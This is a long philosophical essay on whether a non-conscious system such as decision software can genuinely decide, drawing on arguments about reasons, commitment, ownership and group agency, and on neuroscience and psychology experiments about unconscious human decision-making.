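In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel. He thinks that a being with judgement must care whether its picture of the world is right, and that present machines do not. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum adopt his distinction in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*. Like Smith, they put corner-shaped quotation marks around words like "learning" and "decision-making" when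 they apply them to computers, as a reminder that the meaning comes from our interpretation.

Moser and colleagues explain the difference mainly through values. Someone who reckons treats the values, like the rest of the data, as fixed before she starts. Someone who judges works out which values matter as part of understanding the case, and this takes imagination and empathy. A tutor might begin by asking whether the student's excuse is genuine, then decide it matters more whether losing ten marks would keep her from getting a degree. The software could bring up the degree too, but Moser and colleagues would probably say it was still serving a goal somebody else had set.

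They also describe people who reckon. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they write, some governments let figures such as the virus's reproduction number and the capacity of the health system determine their measures. The ministers were presumably conscious, so consciousness does not guarantee judgement. Consciousness could still be necessary for judgement, depending on whether empathy and caring require feelings. If they do, Smith's distinction supports the view that judgement requires phenomenal consciousness. Kant's regress alone supports requiring at most access consciousness, because someone who judges a case must be able to use any fact in the email.

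### Reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which they also developed for war. They claim that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot. A more general version would apply to late dissertations:

1. To decide is to respond to reasons as reasons.
2. This takes beliefs and desires, or at least the attitude of counting something as a reason.
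3. Such attitudes require phenomenal consciousness.
4. So a non-conscious system cannot decide.

The phrase "as reasons" excludes causes that explain what someone did but that they did not act on. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis gives the example of missing a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but he did not act on it, as he would if he went to the doctor because he kept oversleeping. The electricity supply likewise helps explain the refusal letter, but the argument depends on whether the software treated anything in the student's email as counting for or against her.

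Purves, Jenkins and Strawser illustrate their claim with a sociopathic soldier, whose description Dombrovszki quotes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). The soldier takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He joins the army because he likes following orders, spares civilians as the rules require, and kills very efficiently. The three argue that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon.

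The example may well show that something is wrong with using such weapons, but it does not help show that machines cannot decide. The soldier decides whom to shoot, even though he cannot act for moral reasons. He is also conscious, so a general lack of conscious experience cannot explain that inability. Acting for the right reasons seems to be required only for deciding well, since a tutor who refuses the student out of spite has still decided to refuse her.

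Much of the later debate was about whether armies may use these weapons. Dombrovszki objects that driverless cars also sometimes have to make life-and-death choices, and few philosophers want to ban them for that. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the original argument unsound. All of these critics could accept that machines have no reasons.

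The most direct claim that acting for a reason requires consciousness appears in a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that acting for a reason requires states such as beliefs and desires, and that these "likely require some kind of phenomenal consciousness", but they offer little further support. They also concede that machines that cannot act for reasons cannot act for bad ones, which would count in the machines' favour if most soldiers acted from evil motives.

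A critic can explain what it is to respond to reasons without mentioning experience. Suppose someone changes the student's email so that the person who died was a neighbour, or the grandmother died after the deadline, or the student had finished the work early and lost it in a flood. If the software's verdicts change as they should, and if it can use the same facts to answer her appeal or handle a similar case, it behaves as though the facts were reasons for it. These abilities distinguish it from a smoke alarm, which responds to smoke but cannot discount it when someone is making toast. On this account, a decider needs access consciousness. A zombie could have that, which is why List thinks a zombie could have free will.

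Defenders will say that the software only behaves as if it had reasons. A grandmother's death counts in a student's favour because it is terrible for the student, and a system that has never found anything terrible may be tracking only a word. But Closer To Truth's essay *Non-conscious on conscious violence* suggests that machines may be perfectly able to value human life, though not in the way a conscious being can, and that this difference explains our horror at letting them kill. If machines can value things without experience, they should also be able to act for reasons without it. Anyone who denies this has to show that a belief or desire with no possible experience behind it is not about anything, which brings back the argument from meaning. If that argument succeeds, the argument from reasons also shows that phenomenal consciousness is needed.

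### Commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued for about twenty years that some choices would remain hard even with better information. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies her work to machines. His example is a choice between becoming an accountant, which pays better, and becoming a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure. A person may find neither career better overall. The two may not seem equally good either, because an extra $500 a year for the accountant would not settle the choice.

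Chang says that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Reasons have then done all they can, and the person has to put herself behind one option. By committing herself to music she gives herself a new reason to choose it. An argument against non-conscious deciders would go like this:

1. Some options are on a par.
2. To decide between them, one has to commit oneself to one of them and so create a reason for it.
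3. Only a conscious being can do that.
4. So a non-conscious system cannot decide between options that are on a par.

This conclusion is narrower than the others, since it allows machines to decide whenever one option is better. But many philosophers reject its starting point. Perhaps one career is better and the person cannot tell which, as Holton thinks often happens. If so, the extra $500 would leave her just as uncertain as before, and the test would not show that there is a fourth relation. Kozlovski replies that there is no right answer for her to know, because money and music share no common scale. The test alone cannot establish this, but the claim is at least plausible for people who know both lives well and still cannot rank them.

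The claim that commitment requires consciousness is weaker. Kozlovski does not defend this claim, and he says it would be easy to write an algorithm that told us what to do in hard cases. He objects that people who used it would give up the power to shape who they are. This gives the musician a reason to make her own choice, but it does not show that the algorithm could not make one.

Software may also be able to commit itself in some sense. A system could pick music, record the pick, and then give artistic pleasure more weight in later choices between cities or ways to spend an evening. Chang could reply that this only changes a number, whereas the musician stakes part of her life on her choice and may come to regret it. But if the difference is regret, the argument needs a further premise about feelings, which does not follow from the existence of hard choices. Kozlovski also gives the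 example of a company that must commit itself to either teamwork or individual efficiency, and few people think a company feels regret.

The argument more naturally supports a requirement of self-consciousness, because the chooser asks whether she is someone who puts security before art, and she cannot ask that without some conception of herself. But the argument is much weaker when the decision is about another person. The primary-school teacher who commits herself to moving the boy up may learn something about her own priorities, but the decision changes his life, and he is no more the author of it than if a program had made it.

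### Ownership

The last argument starts from the thought that a decision has to be somebody's:

1. Every decision belongs to an "I" who makes it.
2. There is such an "I" only where a being is aware of itself as the one deciding.
3. A non-conscious system has no such awareness.
4. So a non-conscious system makes no decisions.

Müller writes that people are tempted to say "I am the one" who perceives, plans and acts. He agrees that this sort of agency needs a central agent who is aware of its decisions and so responsible for them, but says this is a tautology, because it only spells out what a conscious agent is. He finds no argument that intelligent action needs such an agent.

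His main evidence comes from the robots that Rodney Brooks built around 1990. One of them, Allen, worked in layers. The lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. No part of Allen held a complete model of the room or controlled the rest, yet its movements seemed goal-directed. Müller reports that such robots were hard to give new tasks and failed when they had to combine information over time. He also considers the philosopher Robert Kirk's list of what a conscious system must be able to do, including gathering information, assessing its situation and choosing between courses of action in the light of its goals. Müller sees no reason why a system without central control couldn't do these things, provided that the description of them doesn't already assume a central interpreter. He thinks the experience that might accompany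 them does need central control.

Müller doubts that zombies are possible, because he thinks experience is one of the causes of people's actions. This does not commit him to the view that deciding requires consciousness. Experience may help produce people's decisions even if something else could do the same job in a machine, just as a pump can move blood in place of the heart during surgery.

A defender of the ownership argument can fairly reply that acting intelligently is not enough for deciding. Allen avoids a chair intelligently, but it would be odd to say that it decided to. Müller's point therefore removes one possible support for the argument without refuting it. The defender still has to explain why deciding requires self-awareness in particular. Allen also doesn't compare options and has no settled intention, so the accounts of Mele and Holton could explain the oddness just as well.

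Requiring self-awareness would also mean that a hen choosing her nest box does not decide. Aristotle would accept this, but most people would not. People also seem to decide some things without noticing, and if experiments confirm this, deciding cannot require the "I" to be aware of each decision as it makes it. A defender could require only that the decider be self-aware in general, in which case an absent-minded driver who takes her usual turning would still count as deciding.

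Taken at face value, ownership requires self-consciousness, and engineers might be able to build a form of self-consciousness. The department's software could monitor its own refusals and reopen the ones it had got wrong, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that models can detect their own internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) notes that some philosophers think consciousness consists in monitoring one's own states of mind. On their view, a machine that did enough of this would already be conscious. Anyone who still denies that the software owns its decisions must mean that it doesn't feel that it owns them. The argument then requires phenomenal consciousness, but only because it assumes that a decision belongs to nobody unless somebody feels ownership of it.

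## Courts, companies and committees as deciders without consciousness

People say that a court convicted a man, a company closed a factory, or an examination board failed a student. Few of them think the court, company or board itself felt anything, although the people in it did. Philosophers call an organised body a group agent if it has aims and makes decisions of its own. Group agents are the hardest everyday case for the view that only a conscious being can decide, because they seem to decide without having experiences. Someone who holds that view has to say that group agents do not really decide, that they are conscious, or that they can decide only because their members are conscious.

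### Three examiners and one result

A university asks three examiners to assess a dissertation. Under its rules, the student passes if and only if the work meets the standard and is her own. Examiner A thinks the dissertation satisfies both conditions. B thinks it meets the standard but that somebody else wrote it. C is sure the student wrote it but does not think it meets the standard.

| | Meets the standard? | Her own work? | Should she pass? |
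|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board that followed the majority on every question would contradict the rules by holding that the work is good enough and is the student's own, but that she should fail. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two findings and applying the rules to them. The student then passes, although two of the three examiners would fail her. The board could instead vote only on the result, and she would fail by two votes to one. But it could not give her a reason that most of its members accept, since most think the work is good enough and most think it is hers.

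If the board votes on the findings, its decision to pass her is not any one examiner's decision. B and C think it is wrong, and A agrees with it but has no authority to pass anyone alone. The examiners as a whole did not think she should pass either. The same examiners with the same opinions would have failed her under the other procedure, so their opinions alone do not explain the result.

A group can reach a decision that none of its members agrees with, which makes it hard to credit the decision to any one of them. *Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023) describes a company board that will install a safety device if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the company can afford it. If there are three directors, one might doubt that the danger is serious, another that the device works, and the third that the company can afford it. Each director then thinks the board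 should not install the device, but a two-to-one majority accepts each condition, so the board installs it.

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have argued that the problem is general. A group cannot always keep its views consistent if it bases its view on each question only on its members' views on that question. List concludes that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, but often in a way too complicated for a simple summary, such as the majority view, to capture.

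The university's rules for dissertations determine only how the two findings combine, and somebody must still read the dissertation and make them. That is a reply to a sceptic who says that the people who wrote the rules made the decision, as the people who chose the scholarship cutoff may have done.

### Agency seen from outside

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent by what it does, without mentioning experience. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that set out how things should be, which serve as its goals, and it acts on its surroundings to achieve those goals in light of those beliefs. Pettit uses the example of a robot that scans a table for bottles lying on their sides and stands them up, adjusting to each one's size and position.

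List argues that some groups meet this definition because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour well without assuming that they do. Economists explain companies by treating them as agents that try to maximise their expected profit, and scholars of international relations often treat the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two players in a game. Physicists believe in gravity, which they cannot observe directly, for a similar reason. The argument does not cover every collection of people. Treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent explains nothing, and workers on strike may cooperate closely while each remains a separate agent.

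List also applies to groups his other conditions for free will, which are alternative possibilities and control. A court can convict or acquit, and the law requires it to begin with an open mind. List argues that what a court can do depends on its state as a court, which leaves out most of the detail about its members. On this view, the same rules and evidence could lead to either verdict, even if a complete physical description of the judges would allow only one.

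On List's account, a group has control if its intention makes the difference to what it does. The student would not appear on the pass list if the examination board had not intended to pass her, but given that intention, she would appear there even if another clerk had typed the list. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, had already answered the objection that companies are puppets of outside forces. According to List, she argues that companies act from their own capacity to respond to reasons, but says little about whether they could have done otherwise.

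The board of three is a weak example of what List has in mind. If B had changed her mind about the standard, the student would have failed, so individual examiners also make a difference to the result. List can accept this, because he allows that a group's intention and its members' attitudes may both make the difference in a close vote. His own test is a bigger problem for the example, because six answers and a rule fully explain the pass without mentioning what the board believes or wants. He refuses to attribute free will to a simple chess computer for much the same reason.

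Institutions with a longer history do better on this test. A court's earlier decisions may commit it to a result that few of its present judges would choose if free to start again. It is then useful to explain the verdict by the court's past rulings, which a list of today's votes would largely leave out.

Lars Moen objects that strategic voting makes sense only if we look at the members as individuals. If C knows that the board will vote on the findings, she can say that the work is not the student's, even though she believes it is, to make sure that the student fails. Only C's aims explain that vote. List agrees that some explanations need the members, but denies that social science could do without group agents altogether. A more basic objection is that an explanation can be useful without describing what is really there. List treats usefulness as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence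 is evidence that someone can drive, and says that the evidence could be misleading.

### From companies to machines

List describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with "hardware" made of people and their procedures instead of electronics. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he applies the same three conditions for free will to companies and machines. Since he thinks a zombie could meet them, he treats any link between free will and consciousness in people or animals as a fact about those creatures. He does not try to settle whether any current AI system has free will.

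The condition most in doubt for current systems is goal-directed agency. A large language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. Some critics call such models "stochastic parrots" that only produce statistically likely text. List replies, drawing on work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text could develop states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encoded places and times. Whether a particular system has beliefs is therefore largely an empirical question.

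Another objection is that many AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He adds that the free agent would be the whole working system rather than the computer it runs on, just as a person makes choices and her brain does not.

A simple chess computer fails List's test, but he says a system could pass if it were so complex that explaining its behavior without referring to choices was impractical. But complexity alone is a poor guide. If a network scores an essay, nobody may be able to explain the score by tracing the network's calculations, yet saying that it "wanted to be fair" may explain the score no better. A system that books examination rooms is a better candidate if it finds another building when the usual one floods, because its goal helps us predict what it will do next.

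List does not think free will in this sense would be enough to make a machine morally responsible. He thinks chimpanzees probably have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires.

### Whether groups could be conscious

List's argument from groups fails if groups have experiences of their own. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, wrote that he knew of no major contributor to the recent philosophical literature on group attitudes who had explicitly endorsed this idea. But he argues that materialists, who believe that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, should take it seriously.

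Schwitzgebel begins with two imaginary species. "Sirian supersquids" are as intelligent as humans, and their brains are spread across a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send out to hunt while staying connected by light signals. "Antarean antheads" look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but have ten million insects inside them instead of neurons. He thinks most materialists would accept that both are conscious, since they act and talk much as people do. If so, a being can be conscious even if its parts are separated by gaps or are themselves animals. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being need not be clever.

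He then argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually consider important. It pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example by counting its population. It also has a great deal of internal communication. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and Schwitzgebel puts the number of light receptors in a human eye at about 10⁸. If one three-hundredth of what these receptors take in counts as communication between people, the total is similar:

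(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) / 300 = 10¹⁴

The comparison is rough. He admits that people take in very little of this information, but says something similar is true of neurons. He also stresses that quantity is not enough for consciousness, because a huge download would not be conscious.

Some theorists reject group consciousness because they think one conscious being cannot be part of another. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates, and when systems overlap, only the one that integrates the most is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that, on this theory, adding one postal ballot to a large and complicated enough election could make every voter lose consciousness without changing anyone's behavior.

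Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes another principle for denying that the United States is conscious. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle looks ad hoc and may not exclude actual groups. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, uses Tononi's integrated information theory to argue tentatively that group agents are not conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that this conclusion is too hasty because groups could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious, though their experience would differ greatly from their members'.

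The objection that matters most for committees is that the United States may lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from the connections between them. David Chalmers suggested this objection to Schwitzgebel without endorsing it. An examination board's abilities come much more obviously from its individual members. One examiner recognises a copied passage by herself and then tells the others in a sentence or two. So even if the United States is conscious, a committee of three probably is not, and Schwitzgebel's argument does little to reconcile the committee's decisions with the view that deciding requires consciousness.

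### What conscious members contribute

A more promising defence is that a board can decide only because conscious people belong to it. List himself notes that a group agent consists of people, whereas people typically only design an AI system and set it running. He infers that machines could become even more autonomous than groups. But this difference also weakens the analogy between groups and machines. Every finding the examination board adopts comes from someone who has read the dissertation. The board may show that a decider need not itself be conscious, but its decisions still involve conscious people.

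The examiners contribute understanding and can also refuse. If B sees that the board is about to pass work she believes the student copied, she can withhold her signature and demand another look. People can also blame her if she doesn't, though whether having someone answerable for a decision makes it acceptable is a separate question.

Groups also create a difficulty for the argument from meaning. The examination board's finding that "the work is her own" may be about the student only because the examiners' thoughts are. If so, anyone who accepts that the board decides cannot deny that software decides merely because its meaning also comes from people's thoughts. They could still say that the meaning must come from the decider's own parts, not its users. Fred Dretske objected to Schwitzgebel that the country's representations depend on other beings' conscious states, and Schwitzgebel replied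 that the citizens are parts of the country. That reply would help the board, but not software whose programmers and users are outside it.

How the board reaches its decision also matters. If the examiners discuss the case, B can show the others the passage that made her suspicious, and C can explain why she recognises the student's style from earlier essays. If the chair points out that their findings would pass a student whom two of them want to fail, they can reconsider both questions. The board then does more than combine opinions, because information from one member is available to the others and can change the result.

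If the examiners send their answers to an office instead, a spreadsheet can apply the rules and nobody has to consider the case as a whole. Each examiner has decided *that* the work is or is not good enough, but none has decided *to* pass the student. The university would still say that the board passed her. If the university is right, no conscious person has to take the step from the findings to the result.

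Three programs could replace the three examiners, answering the same two questions and using the same spreadsheet. If the postal board counted as a decider because of its structure, a board of programs should too. Many people would resist that conclusion, which suggests they counted the postal board as a decider because of its members' judgement. They might add that "board" is now only a name for scoring software with three formulas.

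The programs could also be language models that read one another's findings, raise objections and reopen a case when the findings and the result conflict. By List's criteria, this group might come closer to deciding than the human examiners who never confer, even if no part of it is conscious. Anyone who thinks the postal board decides and the language models do not would need to explain why the members' conscious experience matters more than the group's reasoning.

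Many real boards may soon include both people and AI systems. The programme for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy. If software took C's place on the examination board and gave the same answers, its "yes" on authorship would be enough to pass the student, given what A and B think. B could challenge that answer in a meeting, but if all the answers went straight to the spreadsheet, A and B would have no chance to notice that the board was passing a student whom B would fail.

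## Experiments on deciding without awareness in people

The members of an examination board are conscious, but they need not be conscious of everything that goes into their decisions. An examiner might read a dissertation in the morning, think about other things all day and find by dinner that she has made up her mind. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how much human decision-making happens this way. Some have timed decisions to see whether the brain commits to a choice before the person is aware of it. Others have distracted people while they weighed their options, or hidden facts that a good decision depends on.

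In most of these studies, being aware of something means being able to report it. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, calls this "report-level" awareness. The results therefore bear mainly on access consciousness, since a person could conceivably have an experience too faint or brief to report.

### The timing of commitment

In 1965 the neurologists Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity, recorded from the scalp, that can begin a second or more before a person makes a spontaneous movement. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet compared its timing with when people become aware of wanting to move. His participants watched a fast-moving clock, flexed their right wrist whenever they wished, and then reported what the clock had shown when they first felt the urge. When Libet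 regularly reminded them not to plan ahead, the potential began on average 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but they reported first feeling the urge only 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain "decides" about a third of a second before the person knows about it.

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a much longer gap in 2008. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they liked. From earlier activity in prefrontal and parietal areas, the researchers could predict which button a person would press, but only with about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. According to *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain*, the activity can look like an unconscious decision up to ten seconds before the movement. But a slight leaning towards one button, perhaps left over from the previous press, could account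 for the accuracy, and a person who leans towards an option has not yet decided on it.

Libet's conclusion also requires the early activity to be a decision, and Mele sees no good reason to think it is. Researchers have asked participants about urges, intentions or decisions, which are different things. Someone can feel an urge to leave throughout a dull meeting without ever deciding to go. In his 2009 book *Effective Intentions*, Mele argues that any decision to flex comes much later than 550 milliseconds before the movement, around when people say they became aware of it. Reaction times support this view. People waiting for a signal to flex usually move within about a quarter of a second of it, so an intention to move now doesn't seem to need half a second to take effect. Mele also doubts that people can accurately report when they became aware.

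Some writers add that if unconscious brain events cause a conscious decision, the decision itself cannot cause anything. Mele replies that an event can have a cause and still cause something else, as when lighting a firecracker's fuse makes it burn and the burning fuse causes the explosion. *Free will debates* also points out that before any of the activity Libet measured, his participants had consciously agreed to the rules and intended to move soon, so at most their brains settled the exact moment without their conscious involvement.

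#### Noise that crosses a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the readiness potential is not preparation at all. They modelled the brain's choice of when to move as a running total that random noise pushes up and down:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

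Here *x* is the level of activity in the motor system, *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *c* sets the size of the noise, and *ξ* is a new random number at each step. The person moves when *x* first reaches a threshold. Without noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k*. If that level is slightly below the threshold, only a random rise in activity can start a movement.

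Researchers calculate the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. Brain activity changes gradually, so if it is at the threshold for movement now, it was probably fairly high a moment ago. The average will therefore slope towards the threshold even without a purposeful build-up. A river's level, averaged over the hours before each time it overflowed a wall, would show the same kind of slope.

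Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential of 14 people, accounting for 96% of its variation. In a second experiment, a click sometimes interrupted the wait, and participants had to press as soon as they heard it. If activity drifts all the time, the fastest responses should come when it is already near the threshold. The researchers did find a slow drift before the fastest third of responses that began well before the click. Since participants could not predict the clicks, the drift could not have been preparation for them.

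They compare crossing the threshold to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, because the movement then follows unless something quickly intervenes. The crossing is the event in their model that best fits the word "commitment", and it happens at about the time people report the urge to move, which was 152 milliseconds before the movement in their own data. If the model is right, most of Libet's gap disappears.

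Despite the model, researchers still dispute what the potential reflects, according to *Probing for intentions*. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people waiting for a target either chose when to skip the wait or skipped on instruction. Brain activity became less variable from trial to trial before the skips people chose themselves, which suggests a consistent process of preparation in addition to the noise. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* cites a human study in which the potential grew as people learned a task, which noise alone would not obviously explain.

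#### Choices that matter

A person flexing her wrist has no reason to prefer one moment over another, so she is picking rather than choosing, in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense. Mele thinks it is a mistake to generalise from such cases to decisions about whether to accept a job offer or cheat on one's taxes, where people have reasons and often think them through.

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the readiness potential generalises. They recorded the brain activity of 18 people who had rated 50 charitable causes. In some blocks of trials, participants saw two causes and pressed a key to choose which should receive $1,000. In other blocks, each cause received $500 whichever key they pressed. In all blocks, the researchers told them to press as soon as they had decided.

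When the choice mattered, participants took 2.3 seconds on average, and 91% of their choices agreed with their earlier ratings. When it did not matter, they took one second, and agreement fell to 52%, which is close to chance. The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the presses that made no difference but could not detect one before the choices that mattered. Its typical downward slope appeared in 14 of the 18 participants for the arbitrary presses and in only five for the donations. The longer thinking time does not seem to explain this, because the difference remained when the researchers compared each person's quickest donation choices with their slowest arbitrary ones.

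The study had only 18 participants, and one of its six analyses was inconclusive about whether the potential was absent before donations. Maoz and colleagues allow that it may only have been much weaker. Either way, the potential cannot be a general sign of unconscious deciding, because such a sign should appear before both kinds of choice. But they did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, and they say they have no positive evidence that consciousness does more in the choices that matter. Some brain activity must come before a choice between charities, and it might also come before awareness.

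#### Acting without knowing it

Better evidence that people can choose an action without being aware of it comes from facilitated communication, a technique the psychologist Daniel Wegner discussed in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). A facilitator held the hand of a client with a condition such as autism or cerebral palsy over a keyboard. Clients who had never communicated before seemed to type whole sentences. Investigators discovered that the facilitators were controlling the typing, although many sincerely believed they were not.

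Wegner argued from cases like this that conscious intentions never cause our actions. He assumed that either conscious will or automatic processes must produce all our actions, perhaps with a few exceptions. Mele reasonably rejects that assumption, because the two could work together. But even a few such cases count against the argument from ownership, which claims that someone makes a decision only if she is aware of herself as making it. The facilitators selected one word over another and credited the selection to somebody else. Defenders of the argument must either say that nobody decided what to type or retreat to the weaker requirement of self-awareness in general.

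### Choosing while distracted

In 2006 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people sometimes choose better when they don't consciously think about the choice. Participants read about four imaginary cars, each described by either four or twelve features. One group then thought about the cars for four minutes while another solved anagrams. The group that thought about the cars chose better when there were four features, but the distracted group chose better when there were twelve. Dijksterhuis argued that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time, whereas unconscious thought can weigh a great many, even while a person does something else.

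Other laboratories had mixed results when they tried to repeat this. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) analysed the earlier studies together and found the advantage only in studies with relatively small samples. They then ran their own experiment on 399 people, under the conditions the theory's supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage for the distracted group. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers on unconscious decision-making often measured awareness badly and overlooked simpler explanations of their best-known results.

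Studies continued to report the effect. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Similar Effects for Resting State and Unconscious Thought*, asked 120 Chinese students to choose the best of four jobs. The students saw 48 facts, twelve about each job, one at a time for four seconds each. Nine of the twelve facts about the best job were good, compared with three for the worst. For the next four minutes, one group thought about the jobs, one solved anagrams, one spent two minutes on each of these tasks, and one rested with closed eyes. In the resting group, 80% chose the best job, compared with 77% of the anagram group and 53% of those who thought throughout.

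Each group had 30 students, so the anagram and thinking groups differed by seven people, and the overall differences in accuracy fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was clearer in the students' ratings of each job out of 30. On average, the anagram group rated the best job about 13 points above the worst, compared with five points in the thinking group.

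Hu and colleagues then ran the experiment on 170 more students, listing all the facts about a job on one page. The anagram group again separated the jobs better than the thinking group, by 13 points to seven. But the results for students who thought for two minutes and then solved anagrams were inconsistent. In the first experiment they did almost as well as the anagram group, and in the second almost as badly as the thinking group. That makes it harder to attribute the results to a stable advantage of unconscious thought. Given the much larger study by Nieuwenstein and colleagues, the advantage seems more likely to be unreliable or absent.

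Even a reliable advantage would not show that the students had unconsciously weighed the jobs while solving anagrams. Hu and colleagues had asked them to form an overall impression as they read, so many could have had a favourite before the four minutes began. Solving anagrams would not change that impression, whereas a student who went back over 48 half-remembered facts might talk herself out of it. Hu and colleagues consider whether distorted memories explain the poor results of conscious thought. People who rest with their eyes closed may also keep thinking about the jobs, whatever their instructions.

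Lumer thinks unconscious processes get only simple cases right. This is a theoretical reason to doubt the effect, since choosing among four jobs with twelve features each is not simple. He admits that people rarely deliberate fully and usually take shortcuts. But the shortcuts need safeguards to catch a quick choice that is about to go badly wrong, and he thinks these safeguards depend on consciousness too.

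Lumer does not deny that unconscious factors influence people, and he considers them case by case, from hidden motives to complete unconscious deliberations. One example is a well-known report that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, although a later team that timed walkers with infrared sensors could not reproduce the result. He rejects as far-fetched the "display thesis", the view that conscious deliberation only informs us of decisions already made elsewhere in the mind. If true, it would be a serious problem for his theory.

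Lumer also considers a hypothetical person who weighs her options and forms an intention entirely unconsciously. Her behaviour might meet all the usual conditions for an action, since an intention would have caused it. He thinks it is debatable whether the behaviour would be an action, but he is sure that she would not be acting freely or be responsible, because her conscious self would have no control over it. He concludes that we should be more watchful for unconscious influences but don't need to change our concept of action.

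### Deciding on facts one has not seen

Experimenters can also hide a single fact and see whether it still affects a choice. In masking, they flash a word for a few hundredths of a second between strings of random letters, so that people cannot tell what it was. Masked words and numbers can speed up or slow down people's responses to what they see next. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants saw faces with masked job titles such as "manager" or "postman", and the titles influenced their later estimates of those people's earnings. Critics have replied that some effects of masked stimuli come from automatic links between a stimulus and a response, which would not require understanding what the stimulus means.

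Learning from hidden cues is harder. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people learned to gamble after masked symbols that predicted a win and to hold back after symbols that predicted a loss. Lina Skora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2021 paper "Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans". In 2023 they published a repeat of Pessiglione's experiment. When they used the original method, participants again seemed to learn, but the researchers could not establish that all of them had been unaware of the symbols. When they adjusted the display time for each person and checked awareness on every trial, they found evidence that people did not learn.

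These studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from them which kinds of decision need awareness. Remiszewski and colleagues therefore used the same masking throughout an experiment and changed only the decision. Forty Polish speakers each made 60 decisions, 20 at each of three levels:

- At the simple level, participants read that Edward was either clever or stupid, with the last word masked, and had to say whether they would advise a friend to hire him.
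- At the medium level, they first read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist. The masked word then gave John's profession as physicist or accountant, and they had to advise Mary.
- At the complex level, Mary wanted somebody with a science degree. The masked word was again "physicist" or "accountant", so participants had to work out whether John would qualify.

The masked words were shown for about 32 milliseconds on average. The researchers had shortened the display for anyone who did too well at telling masked words from made-up ones. In a test of awareness using this task, participants were right 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

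| Decision | Correct answers | Bayes factor for better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 57.9% | 187 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 8.4 |
| Complex | 52.3% | 0.44 |

The Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are if people differ from chance than if they are guessing. A value of 187 is very strong evidence, 8.4 is moderate, and 0.44 slightly favours guessing. The effects were small. Someone who guessed on 20 simple decisions would get ten right on average, and these participants got between eleven and twelve. When the researchers left the last word clearly visible, people were right 94% of the time.

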